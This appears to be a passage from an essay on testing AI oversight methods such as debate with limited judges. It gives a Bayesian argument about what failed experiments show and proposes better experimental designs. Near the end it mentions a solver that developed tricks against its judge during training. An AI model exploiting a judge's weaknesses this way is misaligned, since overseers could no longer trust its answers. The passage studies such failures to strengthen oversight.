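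Checking divides so well here because every step is formal. Each module either follows from earlier results by the rules or it doesn't, and if all of them do, the conclusion is true. A bug in one of the independent kernels is also unlikely to be in all of them. Combining the modules requires no judgement, whereas with a story, a worker can describe a page accurately and still mislead whoever combines the reports, as the account of the brawl does in *The Soul Eaters*.

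A supervisor can sometimes confirm a result, such as a proof, without understanding how anyone reached it, and the size of the ability gap then hardly matters. But this requires stating the goal formally, which nobody can do for good medical advice or for finding the moment in a story when one sister stops trusting another. Being able to check a proof also doesn't show whether many workers could have found it if each had seen only a small part.

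### What a failure can show

Hidden-story experiments are easier than real supervision in several ways, which suggests that failures should be more informative than successes. If a judge whose reasoning is unimpaired can't find the truth even with verified quotations and an answerable question, there is little reason to expect a judge to do better on a superhuman task.

Bayes' rule makes the argument more precise. Let p be the initial probability that a method would work on superhuman tasks. Let a be its chance of passing the restricted test if it would work on them, and b its chance of passing if it wouldn't. Then:

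probability that it works, after a pass = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

probability that it works, after a failure = p(1 − a) / (p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b))

Here are two hypothetical tests of a method that initially has a 50% chance of being good. In the unreliable test, a good method often fails for unrelated reasons, such as badly written prompts.

| | Reliable test | Unreliable test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing if the method works on superhuman tasks | 90% | 60% |
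| Chance of passing if it doesn't | 60% | 40% |
| Probability that it works, after a pass | 60% | 60% |
| Probability that it works, after a failure | 20% | 40% |

Failing the reliable test lowers the probability by 30 points, while passing raises it by only 10. With the unreliable test, either result moves it by 10 points, so a failure is no more informative than a pass.

Many of the experiments on oversight have probably been closer to the unreliable test. The QuALITY debates of 2022 failed, but that didn't show that debate can't work, since Michael and colleagues got better results a year later with a different design. The 2026 training experiment also failed in early runs, until the researchers limited the length of the critiques.

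A failure is more convincing when the experimenter has ruled out the ordinary explanations, that the helper didn't know the answer or that the judge couldn't use good evidence. Elasky and colleagues checked for both in the pairs that gained nothing from debate. Neither critic had a useful advantage over its judge, so those failures are evidence about when debate works but only weak evidence against debate in general.

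The argument also assumes that the restricted task is easier in every way that matters, which isn't always true. A judge who sees 3.5% of a story has far less information than a supervisor who can read the AI system's full answer, look things up and spend a week on it. A method could fail because of the restriction and still be useful to someone without it.

### Making a restricted experiment more informative

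An experiment can directly test the assumption that only the size of a gap matters. Suppose a judge gets 95% of a set of questions right under normal conditions. In one version, the experimenter hides enough text to lower its unaided accuracy to 70%. In another, the judge sees all the text, but the experimenter cuts its reasoning until it also scores 70%. The same debaters then try to help the judge in both versions. If debate raises the two scores by about the same amount, hiding text is a reasonable substitute for limiting ability, at least for that task. Ordinary questions about short stories may be too easy for this test, because a strong model might still answer most of them without reasoning.

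Repeating the comparison at several sizes would be better still, because a single result can't show a trend. A method that recovers 80% of a ten-point gap and 75% of a forty-point gap is more promising than one that falls from 90% to 30%, even though the second does better on the smaller gap. Nobody can be sure that a trend will continue on superhuman tasks.

The questions should also be less convenient. Even with short stories, an experimenter could include questions that the text doesn't settle or for which both answers are wrong, make correct answers much rarer than incorrect ones, and not tell the judge about either change. It would be particularly useful to learn whether judges can tell when a debate hasn't given them enough information to decide.

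Experimenters should also check whether judges reach the right verdict for the right reasons. In most of these experiments, a judge who rejects a wrong answer because of an imaginary flaw is scored as correct. Recchia and colleagues assembled five datasets of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the invented language Lojban. Experts confirmed which solutions are correct and marked the errors in the others, so an experimenter can see whether a judge found the real error. Checking this matters for harder problems because a judge who relies on superficial signs of a bad argument may do badly when those signs are missing.

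For tasks closer to real supervision, Bowkis and colleagues suggest research problems that scientists solved after a model's training cutoff. The experimenter knows how the research turned out, but neither the model nor a non-expert judge does. These problems involve conflicting studies and uncertain evidence, so they test how well a method combines partial answers better than a story with one correct option does.

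Finally, the helpers should have time to learn the judge's weaknesses. In the mathematics experiment, the solver's tricks developed only as training went on, so a test at the start would have missed most of them. Radhakrishnan proposed training a judge and a debater together on several tasks with known answers, then freezing the judge and continuing to train a debater on a new task. If the experimenter also fixed the other settings beforehand and looked at the new task's answers only at the end, nobody could adjust the method along the way to make it succeed.
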